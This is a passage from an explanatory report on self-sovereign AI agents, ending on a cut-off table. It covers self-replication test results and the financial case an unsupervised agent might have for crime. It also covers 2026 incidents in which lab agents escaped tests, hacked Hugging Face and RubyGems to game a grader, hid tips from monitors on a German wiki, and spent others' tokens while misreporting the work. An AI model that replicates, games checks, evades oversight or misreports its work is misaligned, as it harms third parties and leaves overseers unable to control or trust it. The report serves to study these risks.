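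People did much of the work of keeping the line of agents going. The developers wrote a patch that spread an agent's money over seven possible launches, then replaced it with a more elaborate system of random launches. Human buyers supplied the money. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that people who held a parent's tokens voted on the characteristics and purpose of its children. The agents also needed X to reach buyers, but X limited how much they could post and required a verified phone number for accounts that used its developer tools.

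Phala nevertheless advertises the agents as evolving "without human intervention". Hu and Rong's later paper, *Sovereign Agents*, describes the agents as impossible for their developers to terminate, but their earlier case study reports that the developers had a "kill switch" that could end any of them at will. The case study is more reliable on this point because it draws on interviews with the people who built the system. If it is right, Spore.fun's agents could reproduce and pay for their own computing, but they survived only as long as the developers allowed it.

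Agents in a more recent experiment also showed both initiative and dependence. *OpenLife* (2026) describes long-running AI agents that responded to setbacks by changing strategy, for instance by writing fewer but more distinctive pieces. One agent published a book of its essays, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. *OpenLife* reports that this was the first income any of the agents had earned outside the tasks the researchers assigned. Five dollars would pay for a few hours on a rented processor, so the agents could adapt but were far from able to finance copies of themselves.

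### What replication tests have measured

Spore.fun's agents copied their settings and started new accounts on a platform built for the purpose. It is harder for an agent to move its whole model to a machine that nobody has prepared for it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed RepliBench, a set of tests that measure the skills this would take. The tests cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining compute, copying the agent onto that compute and keeping it running there. Tasks include buying time from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

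AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and compute, and worse at copying themselves onto that compute and keeping access to it.

RepliBench tests each skill separately and in simplified form, while a real agent would need all of them in sequence, so these scores do not mean that a model could replicate in 60% of attempts. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of the four stages, and success at one stage did not affect the others, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. AISI concluded that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

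In May 2026 researchers at Palisade Research published a test of the whole sequence. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, instructed agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a model and its supporting software there, and get the new copy running. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered requests. The results on the first server were:

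| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
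| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The Qwen models, which are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights stay on their developers' computers, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can set up another AI agent on a stranger's machine. To escape, a Claude model would first have to obtain its own weights.

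Breaking into the server was often easier than copying the model. Claude Opus 4 took control of the server in all 36 attempts but transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. The largest Qwen model gained control in 30 of the 47 attempts it did not refuse. It then had to hand the copying to a second agent, which started in only 15 of those 30. Twelve of these agents found the model's files, and nine transferred them and got the copy working. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to transfers timing out and agents running out of working memory, both of which better supporting software might fix.

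The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. The largest Qwen model's success rate, excluding refusals, fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave one instruction to a smaller Qwen model on a machine in Canada. Over the next 2 hours and 41 minutes, it and its copies spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India without further human help, and the researchers then ended the experiment. This shows that a chain is possible, but a single completed run does not give a success rate.

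An agent with a low success rate may still spread, since it can try again after failing. Each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite an estimate by the security firm Mandiant that organisations take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. On those figures alone, copies would start far faster than defenders removed them. But the 30 to 60 minutes excludes the time an agent would need to find a suitable server, because the researchers told each agent which one to attack. Each server had one simple flaw, no active defences, login details stored within reach and processors powerful enough to run the model. Few servers on the internet have such processors, and Air and colleagues think finding ones an agent could break into would probably be the main bottleneck.

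Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous abilities, has since studied much more common machines. In October 2026 it published experiments on internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes, which often have poor security. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) could complete many of the steps but struggled with the full sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it, though only in simplified tests that left out some security steps.

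Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports that a model with 9 billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Running on a device is only one step in self-replication, and Anthropic said no fully autonomous replicator existed. It forecast that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that versions carrying their own weights would follow soon after.

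A model's success at copying itself depended heavily on the target in the two sets of tests. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, copied itself in a third of the attempts it did not refuse, on a server that already had everything it needed. Models of similar size had trouble completing the sequence on household devices.

All these tests measure what agents can do when asked to copy themselves. Air and colleagues note that AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts at this in its evaluations, although other researchers have observed models trying to copy their weights in scenarios designed to provoke such attempts.

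### Hardware, rentals and borrowed models

The weights of the largest Qwen model in the Palisade tests take up about 119 gigabytes. The model needs two of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller models run on a single A100, an older Nvidia processor, for $1 to $2 an hour. Running one copy for a week would cost $840 to $1,344 for the large model and $168 to $336 for a small one. The $200 that Benavides's blogging agent reportedly earned in a week would cover one small copy only if the rent was near the bottom of that range.

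An agent has to choose between a stronger model, which would probably earn more, and a smaller one, which can run on far more machines. At the same ratio of size to parameters, a model with a trillion parameters would take up nearly 1,000 gigabytes. Each H100 in the test has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy would need at least 13 of them, at roughly $33 to $52 an hour. Air and colleagues point out that a high-end home graphics card can run models the size of their smaller Qwen models.

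Renting on a large scale also attracts attention. Fifty copies of the larger Qwen model would occupy 100 H100s and cost $42,000 to $67,200 a week, and a cloud company would normally want to know who was behind an order of that size. A single copy would be much less conspicuous, since customers who rent AI hardware ordinarily move large files and keep processors busy. Each host also sees only the copies on its own machines, which is a problem for any rule that relies on cloud providers to notice them.

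Payment and identity checks are a further obstacle. *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, a summary of TechCrunch reporting by the Albanian news site Albeu, describes lasting access to servers as the main thing agents lack outside the laboratory. It also reports a warning from Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that unauthorised copying may be more likely inside an environment already set up to run powerful models. An agent that copied itself within an AI company's own systems would not have to rent servers or pass an identity check, but the company would control all the hardware it ran on, at least until it got out.

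An agent can avoid most of the hardware problem by buying access to a model from a company instead of running the model itself. Each copy then needs only a cheap server for its code, keys and memory. Copies are easier to start this way, but they all depend on one supplier. If that supplier cut them off, the agent could switch to another, and it might find several offering the same model if the weights are open. If no other company offered the model, the agent would have to use a different one, which might not do the work as well.

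### Agents whose operators have died

An agent that pays its own running costs does not stop when its owner dies. The owner can no longer switch it off, but the agent also loses the person who could repair it, add money when its income falls short or replace a model that its supplier has withdrawn. Spore.fun's developers had to redesign its launches twice within a few months, and an agent without an owner would have to solve similar problems itself.

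In the birth-death model, a line that reaches zero copies is gone forever, but new funds can revive a bankrupt agent on a blockchain if the rest of the agent has survived. If its keys existed only inside a processor that somebody has since thrown away, new money would not bring it back.

Hu and Fangting use their fictional standard for 2035 to explore what a society might do about agents that lose their owners. People could terminate the agents, but the infrastructure may provide no way to do it. They could let the agents go free, but then nobody would be answerable for them. The standard instead relies on inheritance. Every agent must have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not, verified humans vote on a new steward, and if too few vote, the agent becomes common property.

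They then look for ways to defeat their own rules. Somebody could bribe the registry to declare a living owner dead and take over the agents, or hide a real death and keep collecting the income. The heir to a valuable agent would even have a financial motive to murder its owner. Requiring more witnesses and allowing time for objections would help, but each safeguard brings back the kind of trusted institution that blockchains were meant to make unnecessary.

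In the last stage of the scenario, the agent creates a false human identity and names it as heir. When the owner dies, the registry records a lawful succession to a person who does not exist, so the agent in effect owns itself. Hu and Fangting see no final fix, because any rule that requires a human owner is only as reliable as the test of whether the owner is human.

If nobody can switch such an agent off, Hu and Fangting expect people to control its surroundings instead. Companies could freeze its stablecoins or refuse to list its services, much as wardens fence in an invasive species they cannot eradicate. Some people might object even to that. Hu and Fangting point out that the United States protects its wild mustangs, which descend from escaped domestic horses, and they expect some ownerless agents to find human defenders too.

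## Why an agent with no operator might turn to crime

An agent whose lawful work only covers its costs could turn to crime to pay for copies of itself. Whether it would do so depends partly on how it came to be running without an operator.

A criminal could build an agent for crime and then give up control of it. Qu and colleagues point out that a developer could write fraud or phishing into an agent's objective from the start. The agent then wouldn't have to change, but it would need a model that will do the work. The criminal's motive for giving up control is harder to explain, because doing so usually means giving up the money too. Qu and colleagues think the law may not deter people who act out of ideology or malice, particularly if agents are cheap to launch. A criminal could also lose control by dying or going to prison while the agent was still running.

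A lawful agent could drift into crime because crime pays better. This assumes that the agent can choose its own methods and carry out the crime, and that its model doesn't refuse.

An agent might also turn to crime because it can't get lawful work. Marketplaces that check identity already exclude sellers with no legal name, and Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that a crackdown on all self-sovereign agents would push more of them into crime. An excluded agent only needs crime to cover its running costs. But it must also be disposed to break the law rather than shut down. An agent with firm instructions to earn money lawfully or not at all would shut down when its wallet was empty.

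### How drift would happen

Qu and colleagues' argument applies even to an agent that keeps the goal its developer gave it, such as steady revenue. It runs as follows:

1. The agent keeps track of what each kind of work earns.
2. It adapts by doing more of whatever earns most.
3. Some crime earns more than the lawful work available to it.
4. Nobody is supervising the agent, so nobody objects.

Qu and colleagues do not test this. Their real examples are all of people deliberately using language models for spam, phishing and social engineering.

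A level 4 agent monitors its income by definition, so it would have the feedback, but that feedback might never lead it to crime. An agent can learn by trial and error only from what it has tried, and one that writes blog posts will not commit extortion by chance. It might turn to crime gradually, moving from exaggerated product reviews to invented ones, and then to selling products that don't exist. It might also skip these steps, since a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about fraud and can work out that fraud is profitable.

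In purely financial terms, crime is the better choice for an agent when

p × s × L > R

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, L is the victim's loss, s is the share of the loss that the agent keeps, and R is what the agent could have earned lawfully in the same running time. The FBI received about 453,000 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud in 2025, with reported losses of over $17.7 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That comes to about $39,000 per complaint. A blogging agent that makes $200 in a week of continuous running earns about $12 in ten hours. If an agent kept a tenth of the average loss, ten-hour fraud attempts would pay better than blogging even if only one in 330 succeeded.

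The $39,000 average is probably too high for a typical fraud, because a few very large losses raise it and many people who lose small sums never complain. Even if it were ten times too high, one success in 33 attempts would be enough. Better lawful work changes the result more. The best agent might expect $83 from each freelance project at the median price. It would then need one fraud in 47 to succeed, assuming an attempt cost as much as a project.

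Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies in "bug bounties", the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws. The attacker had also broken into and extorted both companies. In a separate case from 2025, a criminal demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. Victims may not pay such demands, but if one in a hundred paid $500,000, the average income per victim would be $5,000, the same as the larger bounty.

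Competition could make fraud less profitable if thousands of agents approached the same victims with the same story, just as Ball expects it to lower the pay for piecework. Ball says only that crime has high margins "at least sometimes".

Even without an operator, other parties could object to an agent's crimes. A company that supplies the agent's inference would have a reason to close its account, and hosts could act on complaints from victims. But these complaints would come after the harm was done, whereas an operator might have noticed earlier that the agent was, for example, inventing reviews.

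### Whether the model would refuse

A well-aligned model might refuse to commit crimes even when they pay better than legal work. Qu and colleagues accept that training a model to respect legal and ethical limits can make drift into crime much less likely. They don't expect training to prevent it entirely, because the financial pressure continues for as long as the agent runs, and the agent may face circumstances its training didn't cover.

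Models sometimes refuse to carry out attacks. In Palisade Research's replication tests, the largest Qwen model refused more than half of the requests to attack test machines, while a smaller and newer one refused none. Refusal rates can therefore differ greatly even between models from one company, though these tests may not show how the models would respond if the target were a real victim.

People can also talk a model out of refusing. Spies in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, concludes from this that safety training was inadequate against persistent manipulation. This matters most for an agent built by a criminal, who can include the cover story in its instructions, and less for an agent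 that drifts into crime without anyone lying to it.

Drift is better judged by what a model does when it has a goal and nobody is urging it to cheat. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite work by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found that agents with flexible tools can exploit loopholes and game the checks on them. In the freelance tests, GPT-5.5 faked its picture of a bathroom although nobody had asked it to deceive the client. Both are evidence of dishonesty in pursuit of a good result. However, faking a picture is far less serious than extortion, and neither case involved a model giving up lawful income for a more profitable crime.

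A model may also fail to recognise a crime when it is given only a small part of it. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers' software divided the operation into technical tasks that each looked legitimate. A self-sovereign agent could do something similar by buying inference from several companies, using one model to choose the targets and others to each handle a small part of the work.

Ball argues that even if alignment worked perfectly for the companies that tried it, nobody could impose it on every AI company. Criminals also have their own models. Csernatoni and Pawlak mention WormGPT, which is sold without the usual restrictions. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it further until it stops refusing. This retraining takes deliberate effort, so it is again a greater concern with agents built for crime than with agents that drift.

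A population of agents could become more criminal even if no single agent changed. Suppose that each copy runs for an average of one week before someone removes it. Lawful copies make up 99% of the population and each start an average of one new copy a week, so their number stays level. The other 1% commit crimes and can afford to start an average of 1.1 a week. On average, the criminal copies would outnumber the lawful ones after about 46 weeks. This requires some copies to be willing to commit crimes at the start, and copies that run the same model with the same instructions may all refuse. The criminal copies would also attract more takedowns, and a 10% higher removal rate would cancel their advantage.

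### Which crimes would suit an agent

A self-sovereign agent would do best at crimes it can commit entirely online and that pay in a form it can hold. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported $8.6 billion in losses to investment fraud in 2025, by far the most of any type of crime. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, came next at $3 billion. Fake technical and customer support cost victims $2.1 billion, personal data breaches $1.3 billion and romance scams $929 million.

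Investment fraud suits an agent particularly well because it is often a long confidence trick carried out by message, and an agent can keep up many conversations at once without tiring. According to the security association ASIS International, $7.2 billion of investment fraud losses involved cryptocurrency. Across all types of crime, cryptocurrency losses were $11.366 billion out of a total of $20.877 billion, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026).

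These figures are victims' losses, and an agent would keep only part of that money. If a victim sends cryptocurrency to the agent's own wallet, the agent has almost all of it immediately and can spend it on servers without converting it to dollars, though an issuer may freeze any stablecoins. A bank transfer is much less useful because an agent without a bank account needs a person to receive the money, and that person can take a large cut or keep it all. An agent might therefore keep most of a cryptocurrency payment but little or none of a bank transfer, so the tenth assumed above is cautious for cryptocurrency and may be too high for bank transfers.

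If self-sovereign agents caused 1% of the cryptocurrency losses and kept a tenth of that money, they would have about $11.4 million a year, enough to keep about 1,300 copies running continuously at $1 an hour.

An agent can also obtain cryptocurrency through extortion, by threatening to publish stolen data or refusing to unlock it. HSToday lists extortion among the three most frequent complaints, but it is not among IC3's ten costliest crimes, so reported losses must have been below the $282 million lost to card and cheque fraud, which ranked tenth. Companies that pay ransoms may not report them, which would make the official figure too low.

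Ball suggests a new kind of extortion. An agent can read a million words cheaply and in seconds, so it could search public and semi-public data for evidence of people's affairs or concealed sexuality, then demand money to keep quiet. It could also break into companies for more private records. At ten cents per million tokens, the price of Meta's Muse Ember, an agent could read 100,000 tokens about each of 10,000 people for $100. Ball offers the extortion scenario as a plausible guess and gives no example. AI models also still invent things, and the target of a false accusation would have little reason to pay.

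Stealing digital money directly is simpler because the agent doesn't have to persuade anyone. If it finds the secret key to somebody's wallet, it can move the money to its own. It could also sell stolen passwords and account keys, and there is an established trade in both.

Access to AI models is especially valuable to an agent, which can sell it or use it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that criminals break into companies' cloud accounts, run AI models at the companies' expense and resell the access through underground storefronts. In some cases the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, enough to pay for more than eleven years of inference at $1 an hour. Stealing inference would remove a large cost from the agent's break-even condition and let it survive on very little income, at least until the victim noticed the charges.

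Crimes that require someone to be physically present suit an agent less. Qu and colleagues imagine an agent that deals drugs by hiring people to distribute them, and a platform called RentaHuman already lets agents hire people for physical tasks. But the people an agent hired could be arrested and tell the police how they were paid.

### How much AI already does for criminals and spies

Criminals and spies have already delegated a lot of work to AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding weaknesses,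 testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data.

People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. This took little of their time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. But people also had to check the results, because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* adds that the AI exploited existing gaps such as unpatched systems and default passwords, so good security still worked.

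Criminals had used Claude for extortion earlier that year, with people more closely involved. They targeted 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000, according to heise's *Threat report*. Schneier (2025) notes in *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant* that Claude decided which data to steal and studied the victims' finances to set the ransoms. A model given these tasks is already looking for the most profitable way to commit a crime, although in this case a person had made the decision to turn to crime.

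The largest documented case of 2026 involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, one affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In the operations Anthropic describes, people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

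In another 2026 case, an AI agent carried out more stages of a crime, but less competently. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER* that the agent broke into a company's database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Clark, who works for the security firm Sysdig, calls it the first documented extortion operation that a language model ran from end to end. However, ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports that a human set up the infrastructure, found the first login details and chose the victim.

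The agent never saved the encryption key, so the company could not have recovered its records by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note also appears as a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation. It belongs to a real wallet, and Clark can't tell whether the criminal controlled it or the model had reproduced it from its training data. If it came from the training data, any ransom would have gone to a stranger. A human criminal would probably have checked the address, but an agent that relied on ransoms for its income could run out of money through a mistake like this.

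Some security specialists were unimpressed by the attack's methods. In TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*, the consultant John Bambenek points out that the agent got in through a publicly known flaw. But a self-sovereign agent wouldn't need original methods if enough neglected systems were still vulnerable to old ones.

Human involvement fell further during the autumn. In September 2026, Google's analysts had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous series of attack steps against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Two months later, they reported a system that found flaws in popular web applications and exploited them with no human involved. A person had probably still chosen the targets, since comments in the system's files were in Russian and its victims suggested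 an operator with a particular interest in French websites.

These are exceptional cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used AI to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. The share that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, though they note that better detection may explain part of the increase. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* puts losses to AI-enabled fraud at nearly $893 million in 2025, only about 4% of all reported losses. Victims who never realised they were dealing with an AI would be missing from that figure.

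The closest design to an agent that a criminal could launch and leave unattended came to light in October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, the security firm Symantec used a decoy to capture the instructions for an agent meant to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent would run on other people's AI models without paying, steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency for income on the computers it broke into, and reinfect any that their owners had cleaned. The decoy did not run the agent's tools, so the instructions show what its makers intended but not how well it worked.

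## What AI agents did outside their operators' control in 2026

The agents behind the best-documented incidents of 2026 all had operators. Most belonged to AI companies that were training or testing them, and these companies paid for the computing and could switch it off. The incidents are therefore not examples of self-sovereignty, but they show what capable agents do when nobody is supervising them and how long people take to notice.

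### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 7 and 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use the weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and one another.

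METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of what followed. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

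Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that in 30 to 40% of the programs the specified weakness cannot be exploited. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents. On the evening of 8 July, one agent started a message board on a server that OpenAI used to supply its agents with software. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

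Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they concluded that an automatic grader would check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. They set out to fool this grader, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold information about it. OpenAI (2026) at first described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, whereas METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader. There was no such check, so they could apparently have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

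About 700 agents took part in the attack, which reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials and some internal data. They went from their first foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also used four accounts on other online services without permission, one to relay traffic and another to store data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with its public models or datasets.

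Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged it. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. By then they had been inside for about two and a half days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July, when it still did not know whose agents they were.

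It had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial AI models it tried first refused to help because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours. It says this work would usually take days.

OpenAI took longer to find out what had happened. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged activity inside OpenAI's own research network, and on 20 July OpenAI's investigators found evidence that the company's own agents were responsible. That was nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face and a week after Hugging Face had removed them.

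The agents kept running after they lost access to Hugging Face. Many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, but other agents continued inside OpenAI's network, and on 19 July some gained administrator control of part of its cloud system. OpenAI stopped the test after investigating the alert. Its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and by 23 July they reported shutting down all work with the research model and related models. On 29 July they found one more version still running, so OpenAI had needed nine days to find the last of these workloads even though it controlled all of them.

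Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed chances to intervene earlier. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the software server. After discovering that agents had taken it over, staff made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' messages were.

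METR's findings have limits. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed to the questions, and the investigators had six days on its premises. Because the transcripts were so long, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. METR could not rule out that Sol lied, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was examining. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argues that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The basic facts of the intrusion can be established without METR, since Hugging Face kept its own log and OpenAI admits responsibility, but the claims about what the agents were trying to do rely much more on METR's findings.

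### Notes left for later agents

When its run ends, an agent normally loses whatever it learned but didn't write down. The message boards gave later agents access to what earlier ones had discovered.

On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a message on the software server asking others to upload it, the first such note that OpenAI describes. Other agents found the note and copied the practice. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, staff erased the message board without knowing it existed while repairing the server after the July crash. Within two days, the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the first board was in use, so they may have learned the habit in training.

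The agents on the July board roughly divided the work among themselves. One agent, the designated successor to the board's founder, handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to try experiments that could ruin their own scores. METR saw several such runs crash or end early after producing information useful to the others. It thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time.

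OpenAI's agents also used DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Nolan reports that over roughly two months the agents made more than 15,000 edits, in which they shared tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher.

A moderator first noticed what looked like spam on 2 June, according to Business Today (2026). When moderators began deleting the pages, one agent directed the others to a backup. The edits dropped off after the site received visits from OpenAI internet addresses on 21 June, though tbreak notes that a few continued into early July. Outside researchers who later studied the wiki believe that OpenAI's staff had discovered the agents and shut them down.

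If so, OpenAI did not tell the public for more than two months. Reuters reports that Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the pages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story in early September. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Days later, volunteers were still finding new sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

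The wiki matters more for self-sovereign agents than the board inside OpenAI does, because OpenAI could erase its own server but had no control over a website in Germany. Notes on such a site could outlast every machine the agents ran on, although they cannot restart an agent on their own.

### Incidents that took months to trace

RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, had trouble with OpenAI's agents before Hugging Face or the wiki's moderators did. According to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages on 11 and 12 May, and RubyGems closed new registrations for four days. The agents used the packages to fetch publicly available documents from British local councils. Some also tried to steal other users' access keys. The RubyGems team found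 no evidence that they succeeded, but nobody can rule it out.

RubyGems saw the flood of packages as it happened, but the public did not learn whose agents were responsible until September, four months later. Researchers at Nightingale then noticed that hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names or listed authors, and that the agents had sought 49 of the same files as the agents on the wiki. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident and said its agents had used the platform "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". That description fits the council documents better than the attempt to steal keys.

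On 26 June an agent from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent someone else's test cryptocurrency. Its task was to update a trading app and put programs on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network that charges fees in a test currency. OpenAI had not given it a funded wallet. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task*, the agent failed to get free tokens, then checked 362 addresses until it found one with enough to pay the fee. It considered whether using them was ethical and went ahead. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* adds that it regarded the tokens as abandoned and worthless.

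The tokens had no monetary value, so the harm was trivial. But the agent reported the job as finished without mentioning whose funds it had used, and OpenAI found out 91 days later, on 25 September, while reviewing older models' activity. An agent that used this reasoning with real money could empty a wallet that its owner had not abandoned.

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It found that Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed environments and broken into three organisations, starting in April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. One Claude model also planted malicious code in a software repository and tried to access money without permission. The damage appears to have been limited, but the earliest intrusion went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic revealed a fourth incident in September.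 Digital Trends reports that Meta has confirmed its AI hacked another company's system, and CNAS lists Google DeepMind among the companies that have disclosed escapes during cybersecurity tests.

In July, the UK government's AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an agent that used fake identities to try to trick real people into installing malicious code. AISI had published a report on the incident by late August, and says no harm resulted.

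AISI then replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though the same model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A model's answers to ethical questions may therefore be a poor guide to what it does during a task. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to tell how they would behave if they believed the situation was real.

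In the RubyGems and Hugging Face cases, the victims noticed the damage within days, but identifying the operator took much longer. It took that long even though OpenAI had records of what its agents had done and some of the agents had put the company's name on their accounts. A self-sovereign agent might not leave investigators either kind of evidence.

### How close these agents came to self-sovereignty

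The table compares the incidents with the four properties that Qu and colleagues require of a self-sovereign agent.

| Incident | Operational independence | Resource autonomy | Persistence | Adaptive capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
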